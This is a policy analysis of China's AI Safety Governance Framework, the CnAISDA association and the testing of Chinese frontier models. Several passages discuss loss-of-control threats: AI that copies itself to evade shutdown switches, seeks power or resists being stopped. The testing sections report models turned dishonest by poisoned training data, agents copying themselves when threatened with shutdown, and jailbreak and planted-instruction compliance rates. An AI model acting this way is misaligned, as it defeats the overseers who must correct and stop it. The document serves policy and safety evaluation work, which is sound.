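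Version 1.0 already contained a warning that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles. Radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, are missing, although Western lists usually include them. TC260 proposed three main measures:

- keep sensitive data on these weapons out of the training data;
- remove features that people might abuse;
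- trace how customers end up using a system, to prevent uses such as making weapons.

Version 2.0 describes the danger as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to such weapons. Here the phrase means dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people, not an AI system escaping its operators. According to the framework, extremists and terrorists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while it composes an answer. Sheehan and Singer say the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably involves knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

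Version 2.0 again proposes, as one remedy, excluding sensitive data from training, in nearly the same words as version 1.0. This poorly addresses the danger it has just described, because a system that looks up documents can find one that its developers removed from the training data. Filtering is also hard to do well, because a model useful in medicine has to learn a good deal about pathogens. Version 1.0 does not define "sensitive data", so developers have to decide which biological data to exclude.

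### Loss of human control

Version 1.0 lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order, but describes it in dramatic terms. It says that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The Bletchley Declaration is much more restrained and refers to "unintended issues of control".

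Version 1.0's response falls far short of what the threat requires. The table at the end lists only one technical measure against this threat, which is that AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure should have efficient emergency controls. This could help a power company whose software malfunctions, but it does little about a new model that starts copying itself inside the laboratory training it, because laboratories are not among the key sectors listed.

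Version 2.0 gives the risk more prominence. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and recommends a control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". It also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, meaning ways to stop a system at once. These measures are more concrete than anything in version 1.0, but they depend on the system not having learned to avoid being stopped. For example, a switch in the original data centre will not stop a copy that a model has already made of itself on a computer elsewhere.

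TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) takes that kind of problem more seriously. Its preface says that AI shows signs of accelerating its own development by improving itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that development exceed human foresight and control. A new appendix covers agents. OhmyNews compares its approach to personnel management: each agent receives an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when it is retired. An organisation can take all these steps with existing technology, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will not resist being shut down.

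### Thresholds, testers and the decision to release

Version 1.0 recommends that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", but it gives no number and does not explain how to measure reasoning capacity. Version 2.0 names five levels of risk, but SESEC does not report any rule requiring developers to withhold a model at the highest level. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed thresholds for frontier models in its own risk framework.

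Testing in version 1.0 is mostly the job of developers, who should set the objectives, build the test data, choose the methods and write a report with plans for improvement. The authorities should set up a testing system based on levels of risk, but TC260 does not say who would run it. Version 2.0 repeats the call for an assessment system. Sheehan and Singer observe that a growing number of Chinese organisations evaluate AI, but the science of measuring AI risks is immature in China, as it is everywhere.

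Officials were more specific when they presented version 3.0. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on China National Radio's website, 央广网, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. This would be a real improvement on self-assessment alone if the third parties could choose their own tests. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted in the same report that China urgently needs regular specialist testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

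The Framework's least developed part is its guidance on what should stop a release. Version 1.0 tells developers to judge whether a product is ready by the legal and risk management requirements of the target market. If those requirements include no test for bioweapons knowledge, a developer could follow this advice and still release a dangerous model. The CAC can keep a public service off the market, but that power does not come from the Framework.

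### Open-weight models

Version 1.0 treats open release mainly as a source of security. Its clause on supply chains recommends that China make AI technologies available "under open-source terms", alongside the joint development of chips and software. Freely available alternatives make the country less vulnerable if a foreign government can cut off its access to technology. Version 1.0 warns that flaws in a foundation model could spread to products that other companies build on it, but it does not discuss criminals who download a model to misuse it.

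Version 2.0 contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. It says that flaws can spread as users adapt a model, and that freely available foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, with good reason, because it addresses accidental defects but not people who deliberately remove safeguards.

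Several of the Framework's other measures also stop working once anyone can download a model, because its developer can no longer trace what people do with it, cut off a user or shut down every copy at once. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data still helps, since every copy then lacks it, but a user can add it back with further training. The most useful safeguard is therefore to test a model thoroughly before its release, when the developer can still decide to keep it private. A Chinese government that wanted to continue supporting open models could require such tests for only the most capable ones.

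China has not resolved this tension, and there are reasonable arguments for openness. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a version of a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites Chinese developers who argue that security teams can inspect open-weight models and adapt them for defence. The model platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after more restricted American models proved less useful. But attackers can modify open-weight models too. Wen says version 3.0 calls for stronger management of open-source safety, so the drafters evidently see that the earlier advice was not enough.

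### The Bletchley Declaration and the EU code of practice

Many of the risks in the Framework also appear in Western documents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show they comply with the AI Act, is a useful comparison because its safety chapter concentrates on the most capable models. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has written an example of a company safety framework that is based largely on the code and covers four main categories of risk.

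| Risk | Bletchley Declaration | Framework, version 1.0 | METR's example, based on the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named as a particular concern | Automated attacks and cyber weapons | Cyber offence |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Biotechnology is a particular concern | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; missiles | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
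| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | AI that copies itself or seizes control | Loss of control |
| Influence on people | Disinformation | Fake news, cognitive warfare, ideological security | Harmful manipulation |
| Disruption of jobs and social order | Not singled out | Listed | Not a main category |
| Foreign export controls | Absent | Listed | Not a main category |

The first four rows overlap a great deal, but the documents differ in scope. The Bletchley Declaration's passage on catastrophic harm is about frontier AI, and the EU code's safety chapter is about models that could cause large-scale harm. The Framework covers everything from medical software to self-driving cars, and it addresses both password security and the most extreme risks. It includes the risk that AI might help a terrorist build a weapon and the risk of misleading advertisements, but gives Chinese officials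 no guidance on which to address first.

The larger difference from the EU code is in what happens after a developer identifies a risk. In METR's example, the company analyses each risk and the overall risk of a model, then must decide whether they are acceptable. Companies have considerable freedom in setting the limits, but they must set some. Neither the Framework nor the Bletchley Declaration has such a procedure, though the Framework's grading system could eventually serve a similar purpose if TC260 attached consequences to the levels. By that standard, the Framework is the more practical of the two documents China has endorsed.

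### Convergence or a text without enforcement

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, sees version 2.0 as a move towards international norms. He told China Daily that China was responding to widely shared ideas such as "trustworthy AI". In an expert commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, he wrote that the new version had brought existential risks into "policy considerations". Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says in The Standard that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", a view that the comparison of the lists supports.

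A sceptic could object that listing a risk does not commit China to acting on it. Sheehan and Singer leave open how the party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, and note that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The first parts of the Framework to become standards dealt with labelling AI-generated content, which helps against fraud but also makes it easier to trace who published what. The chatbot standard omits the Framework's warnings about weapons.

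The sceptic's case on loss of control has become weaker, because the government has started to turn this risk, one of the more speculative in the Framework, into obligations for developers. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. According to The Standard, their policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The mandatory standard for agents that TC260 is drafting would go further. The Framework alone does not explain these measures, since agents had also become much more capable and several had caused real incidents.

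Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework primarily addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, although it has an official English translation and version 1.0 was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before UN meetings in New York where China presented a different initiative. The audience matters because passages on catastrophe in a mainly diplomatic document might be there to please foreigners. Chinese standards bodies work from the Framework, which is better evidence of convergence than its wording. So far, the convergence is mostly about what could go wrong and much less about when a company must stop.

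### What the Framework offers foreign bodies

The clause on international cooperation in version 1.0 begins by supporting a new AI governance institution within the United Nations. TC260 also mentions APEC and the G20, which include the United States, and BRICS, which does not. It says China should strengthen cooperation with developing countries and with partners in the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas infrastructure programme), and study how to build an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries more say. The clause does not mention safety institutes or the network planned at Seoul four months earlier.

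The list of forums was already in version 1.0, although Geopolitechs presents it as an advance in version 2.0. China's preference for the UN has also continued since version 2.0. A day after version 3.0 came out, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun pointed to the new text and said that China wants the UN to play the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Li, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, emphasised helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities.

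The most useful sentence in version 1.0 for a foreign safety institute is probably the one that encourages AI companies and "institutions" to exchange best practices and develop international safety standards together. It gives a Chinese laboratory or standards committee official backing to talk with UK AISI or CAISI, and neither side would need a seat in the other's organisations. They could also share information about incidents. Version 1.0 proposes a reporting system for AI vulnerabilities and threats that involves developers and service providers, but it does not mention foreign partners. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 also calls for sharing information internationally about new AI threats.

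Joint testing would be harder to arrange. Version 1.0 does not offer foreign testers access to Chinese models, and it requires anyone who provides AI models or algorithms abroad to comply with China's export controls. A developer in Beijing might therefore need permission to send an unreleased model to London for testing. Once the developer has published the weights, British testers can download them.

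## CnAISDA, the body China presents as its safety institute

Since February 2025, foreign safety institutes looking for a Chinese counterpart have been able to contact CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues found that its address and the telephone number it lists belong to Tsinghua University in Beijing. The association has eight member institutions and the backing of some of China's best-known scientists, but it has no known staff of its own, so it is unclear whom a caller would reach.

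### Rival candidates in 2024

Several Chinese panellists enthusiastically supported the idea of a national institute at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference in June 2024, in response to comments by Max Tegmark, the American physicist and AI safety campaigner. Singer and colleagues saw no sign before then that China might set one up. The public call by Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin and the party leadership's decision on AI *anquan* both came in July. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many observers took that decision as a hint that China would soon have an institute to test frontier models.

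Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was one of the most visible contenders. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The second network's name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA now uses. DigiChina also found a website with the same Chinese name, dating from the same month, that named no people or organisations. Even well-informed outsiders would have struggled to tell which candidate, if any, had official support.

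Zeng also directed Beijing-AISI, which acts as a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University, describes it as "rooted in and serving Beijing", but says it also works with institutions across the country and "amplifies China's voice". Shanghai had a similarly named body.

CnAISDA includes neither of the two bodies that most resembled a foreign safety institute. Zeng still appears on its website, because the Institute of Automation is a member. Singer and colleagues think the government chose a coalition to avoid picking a winner. Geopolitechs suspects that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not made up its mind. The two explanations are compatible, but nobody has publicly explained the choice to leave those two bodies out.

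### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA introduced itself on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), reports more than 60 experts, over 150 registrations and an online audience of more than 140,000. Speakers included Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

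Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute and chaired the event, said CnAISDA would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with safety institutes abroad. Much of the programme covered the benefits of AI. A speaker from an industry ministry laboratory described its uses in Chinese farming, business and healthcare, and Yao praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for making large models cheaper.

The Tsinghua account is inconsistent about CnAISDA's name, putting "Development" before "Safety" in its headline and after it in its last paragraph. The Chinese name puts development first. Singer and colleagues suspect the difference is deliberate, with the English name emphasising safety for foreigners and the Chinese name emphasising development for the audience at home. The Chinese name also uses "network" (*wangluo*) where the English uses "association", perhaps to avoid confusion with the International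 Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### Eight members and no staff

Concordia AI sorts the members by type. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation are academic institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) are think tanks under the industry ministry.

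A foreign specialist would have expected most of these members. Of the five organisations that IAPS shortlisted in 2024 as possible partners, all but TC260 are in CnAISDA, either directly or through their university. CCID is a surprising member because it has little connection to AI safety and mainly provides research and services to the government and to industry bodies, such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration, or to speak for industrial development among the safety specialists.

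When CnAISDA launched, its website listed ten "experts" without giving their roles, and it had announced no director. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that it still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that its intended audience is foreign, since a body meant to guide Chinese developers would presumably publish in Chinese.

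The government's support for CnAISDA has become clearer over time. In Paris the association claimed official backing, but Concordia AI noted that no government representative had publicly endorsed it. AI Frontiers reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, later did. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs one of the commission's centres, spoke at a CnAISDA event. These links make the commission the most likely sponsor, but they do not give CnAISDA legal powers, and no known law or regulation assigns it a task.

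### Yao, Xue and Fu

Tsinghua's influence comes mainly from three people who are well connected abroad and in Beijing. Andrew Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. He has also been unusually blunt about AI. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he compared it to creating a far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer et al.).

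Yao helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint warnings. At the fifth, in London in April 2026, participants warned that groups with little technical skill could within a year have some of the cyberattack methods that only states have today, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

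Xue Lan is a public policy scholar who advises the State Council. He chaired a science ministry committee whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not mention her. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and has extensive experience explaining China's views on AI to Americans. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a report from the centre, count 14 rounds of its unofficial dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019.

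In a *South China Morning Post* article on the launch, Fu wrote about the risks of future AI systems but also defended open models. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse, but argued against Yoshua Bengio that their openness makes problems easier to find. Her argument has some merit, but it also suits Chinese industry, since many Chinese companies rely on open models. As a former vice foreign minister, she would be expected to represent national interests while also being sincerely worried about catastrophe.

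None of the three is independent of the state as a Western academic might be. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and Singer and colleagues note that research priorities stay in line with national goals. This closeness to the state also gives Tsinghua's professors more of a hearing in government than most foreign academics get.

### How CnAISDA connects to TC260 and CNCERT

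Neither TC260 nor CNCERT is a member, but according to AI Frontiers, one of the leaders featured on CnAISDA's website is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who chairs TC260's working group on AI security.

Overlap between institutions is harder to establish. The acknowledgments in version 2.0 of the Framework include leading research laboratories and universities, a description that would fit most of CnAISDA's members but does not show that any particular one took part. At the Paris launch, Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, listed among China's achievements a draft plan for AI *anquan* standards that TC260 had circulated a month earlier. CnAISDA's speakers evidently treat the committee's work as part of China's record.

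A foreign institute proposing a better standard could therefore reach the right working group through Zhou. There is no comparable link to CNCERT, so a foreign tester with an incident to report would do better to contact CNCERT directly than to go through Tsinghua.

### The six proposals of the launch document

At the Paris event CnAISDA shared a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese:

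1. Build a global framework in which the UN is the "central platform for governance consultations" and safety institutes hold discussions on common risks and share good practice. The world should stay informed about the most advanced systems and be able to curb dangerous models.
2. Work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. Agree on risks and red lines, set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and spend more on safety research.
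4. Share information about standards, regulation and technology among research institutions, companies and governments.
5. Create international research networks and expert panels on global AI risks, and exchange technical tools.
6. Help developing countries with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing.

The first proposal gives the UN the political role and the institutes a technical one. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that China will discuss frontier AI outside the UN, the forum it usually prefers. The sign is modest, since the UN keeps the central role. At the same event, Cass-Beggs argued instead that extreme risks, such as losing control of a frontier system, depend mostly on coordination among the few countries that have the technology. If he is right, a forum of nearly 200 governments is a poor place to start on the third proposal, which deals with those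 risks.

The aim of curbing dangerous models is also hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. The proposals do not address this problem or say who would decide whether a model is dangerous.

The word "threshold" in the phrase "early warning thresholds" appears only in the English text. The Chinese text is much vaguer and says that countries should give early warning of systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks. The English phrase is the one most likely to interest a safety institute, because a developer can use a threshold to decide when to stop.

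This is probably loose translation rather than an attempt to mislead, because the Chinese version is more specific elsewhere. It assigns the expert panels in the fifth proposal both testing and assessment, while the English leaves out testing. Neither version names a dangerous ability that would trigger a warning, whereas the ministers at Seoul had given two examples.

Both texts use the word "existential", which goes further than the Bletchley Declaration's "catastrophic". But a group of research institutions proposed this wording, so it does not bind the Chinese government even as loosely as Bletchley does. None of the six proposals includes a request for a seat in the Network or an offer of a Chinese model for joint testing.

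### Shanghai, July 2025 and July 2026

CnAISDA's largest known event was a plenary session on AI development and safety, which it hosted in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI gathering. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reported that more than 20 leading experts attended the session, along with Turing Award winners Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson.

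At the plenary, CAICT and three other members released a set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, the nearest CnAISDA has come to a role at home. An industry alliance that works closely with CAICT had published the original version in December 2024, when 17 companies made pledges that included funding safety teams, testing their models and allowing more outside scrutiny. The new version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Its official English title translates *anquan*, which can mean either word, as "Security and Safety".

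According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek signed the first version of the commitments but was missing from the second round, for unknown reasons. CnAISDA could not make it sign. CAICT was given the job of following up with the companies that did, and planned to use public disclosure and testing. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese signatories to a separate set of international commitments, first agreed at Seoul, had fulfilled them, and it called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

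A smaller meeting followed in March 2026, when CnAISDA experts joined Tsinghua scholars to meet visitors from the Safe AI Forum, one of the organisers of the London dialogue. The visitors presented research on how countries might check each other's compliance with an agreement on extreme AI risks, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026).

In July 2026 CnAISDA returned to the Shanghai conference with a closed evening discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Yao spoke about misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion",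 and presented his team's work on automated evaluation. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

The evening was more technical than the Paris launch, and a closed room probably suited a specialist discussion better than a plenary with four laureates. But the participants also discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, a basic question for an association already 17 months old. Tsinghua's account mentions no agreement and names no foreign safety institute among the guests.

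No foreign institute appears to have signed an agreement with CnAISDA since, although Britain, Australia and Canada were all signing agreements with each other in 2026. Foreign bodies have had more success with individual members. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The association also had a low public profile in the second half of the year. From July to October 2026, the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered the Framework, export controls and the talks with Washington, but did not mention CnAISDA. Headlines are a crude measure, though, and a body that meets in private will not generate many.

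### A contact point or a representative office

Singer and colleagues consider the launch a victory for a small group of people who had warned about catastrophic risk for years. They see value in a clear point of contact even if it adds no new capacity, and note that CnAISDA returned to the extreme risks that France and India had played down. They also think the government probably supports CnAISDA more to take part in global discussions than out of fear of catastrophe. Four months later, the same three people were less positive in an AI Frontiers article, which found that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action".

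The best argument for CnAISDA's importance is that its members may influence China's leaders. In April 2025, two months after the launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have helped shape this. That is plausible, given whom Yao and Xue advise, but the timing is weak evidence, because the party leadership's decision on AI *anquan* and the first version of TC260's Framework both predate CnAISDA.

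Any influence the group has on China's leadership had not obviously reached developers by the summer of 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, one of four contributors, says he left Shanghai with the impression that Chinese laboratories treat safety as obeying rules and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. He thought regulators were still mainly concerned with content. That may be changing, since the headline of a September brief from Concordia AI featured the regulator's warnings about loss of control and biological risks.

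Paul Triolo, another contributor, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In his view, China is building a network in which laboratories, universities and standards bodies each do part of the work, and CnAISDA is one element. This describes the Chinese system well, but it is little help to a foreign institute trying to find out who can speak for the whole system. Triolo says China has yet to combine these organisations' strengths into a trusted national capacity for independent evaluation.

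UK AISI and CAISI have no power over developers either, so CnAISDA's lack of it is a weaker objection than it sounds. But those two institutes have their own staff who test models and answer for the results, whereas the people who do this at CnAISDA's member institutions work for those institutions. On its record so far, "representative office" is the better description of the association, and the case for calling it more than that rests on the people associated with it. A foreign institute with an urgent warning might well want Yao or Xue to take it to the leadership, but it would still have to ask the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT to check the finding, and the CAC to take a dangerous service off the market.

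## Who tests Chinese frontier models

Chinese law requires a company to test its chatbot for forbidden content, but not for the ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a network. State-backed laboratories in China test for such abilities on their own initiative, and some developers have promised to do the same. The American and British institutes also test Chinese models, which they can do without permission because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

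### State-backed testers in China

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", so the name does not show whether the tasks concern dangerous abilities or politically sensitive answers. CAICT also leads the AI Industry Alliance and collects safety pledges from its member companies, so it needs the goodwill of firms it judges.

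By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks. More have followed, including a set of frontier tests that Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Most of these researchers work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Institute of Automation. The group includes Zeng Yi, one of the contenders in 2024 to lead a national institute.

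The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a different organisation, despite the similar name. It belongs to CnAISDA and has a long record of contact with foreign researchers, but much less of a public record of testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The best-documented Chinese tests come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, along with a first report assessing existing models against it, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Concordia AI ran the report's biological and chemical tests.

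The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, such as a model that gives decisive help with a biological attack. A yellow line is an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safeguards. The lines divide models into three zones:

- green, where the developer can release the model with ordinary precautions;
- yellow, where it needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation;
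- red, where it should restrict or suspend development or release.

Testers assess a model's risk by considering what it can do, who might misuse it and where people will use it, so the same model can be more dangerous in one setting than in another. This approach is much closer to the thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul than anything in TC260's chatbot standard, but it is a laboratory's proposal and no Chinese developer has to follow it.

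No model crossed a red line in the first report, which covered seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas. They tested 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. The Chinese models included Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and two Qwen models from Alibaba, and the American ones included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The introduction also mentions DeepSeek, but the list of tested models does not include a DeepSeek model.

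| Risk | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking puzzles, and 32 simulated environments to attack | On the puzzles, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks, failed those that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from a mistake |
| Persuasion | Ten recent models tried to change the opinions of other models | Reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier generations |
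| Deception | Models received further training on data with a few flawed examples | Flawed data making up 1 to 5% of the total was enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents built up their own memories and tools | Safety reminders gave only superficial protection |

They also tested whether an agent repeatedly threatened with shutdown would copy itself to another machine, and watched agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where contact with other agents did not seem to make them less safe. They tried remedies too. After one kind of training, a measure of how far models could be talked out of their opinions fell by up to 62%, with no loss of general capability.

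The persuasion result may not apply to people, because the test measured whether a model could sway another model. The update also included no new tests on biological and chemical weapons, but its tests still cover most of what the compulsory chatbot test omits. The hacking puzzles came from Cybench, which the Network also used in its exercise on agents, so Shanghai's testers and the Network's members already use some of the same tools.

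Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI security, co-wrote the report. He is well placed to bring such tests into national standards, though the group's first mandatory standards deal with chatbots and agents, not weapons. A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues chose from models already available by the end of January 2026, so nobody could have used their findings to stop those models from being released.

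### What companies have promised

Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the 16 developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Signatories promise to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess their models' risks and when they would not deploy a model.

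Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise AI firms made at the Seoul summit to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Without regulation, outsiders have been checking whether firms keep their promises. Twelve developers worldwide had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised.

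The people who drafted the Seoul commitments had approached several Chinese companies before the summit, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports, so the companies did not necessarily stay away out of indifference. Seventeen companies then signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Carnegie Endowment sees strong similarities between the two sets of pledges.

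The Chinese commitments differ from the Seoul text, though. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) commits its domestic signatories to set up risk management teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. The most demanding part of the Seoul text is a threshold at which a company would hold a model back, and the summary mentions no such threshold.

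CAICT is supposed to check the domestic pledges through disclosure and tests, but how much it has done is disputed. In an unsigned comment on the AI Frontiers newsletter, a reader says that DeepSeek and other firms disclosed on a CAICT website in July 2025 how they had carried out the pledges. The reader adds that DeepSeek was missing from the "second round" only because that round was a work plan that companies had not yet been asked to sign. The comment is weak evidence, but it offers a simple explanation for an absence that otherwise looks like a withdrawal. Even if the reader is right, a company's description of its own safety work does not replace a test by someone else.

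### CAISI and the DeepSeek reports

CAISI, the American institute, published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025 under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for the government to assess foreign AI. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In its summary, CAISI found that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

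BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. A few months later, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

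CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in more detail. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check its setup before running its own tests. The report is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the release.

| Percentage score on CAISI's tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
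|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

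GLM-5.2 matched the American models in science and mathematics, where all four scored close to the maximum, but was well behind in hacking and programming. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Its safeguards were better than DeepSeek's had been, but uneven. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked an agent to develop an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

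### How far behind: the British tests

UK AISI most wants to know how long defenders have to prepare before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones, whose developers can still watch for misuse and cut off users. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that interval by finding the earlier closed model that each open one matches.

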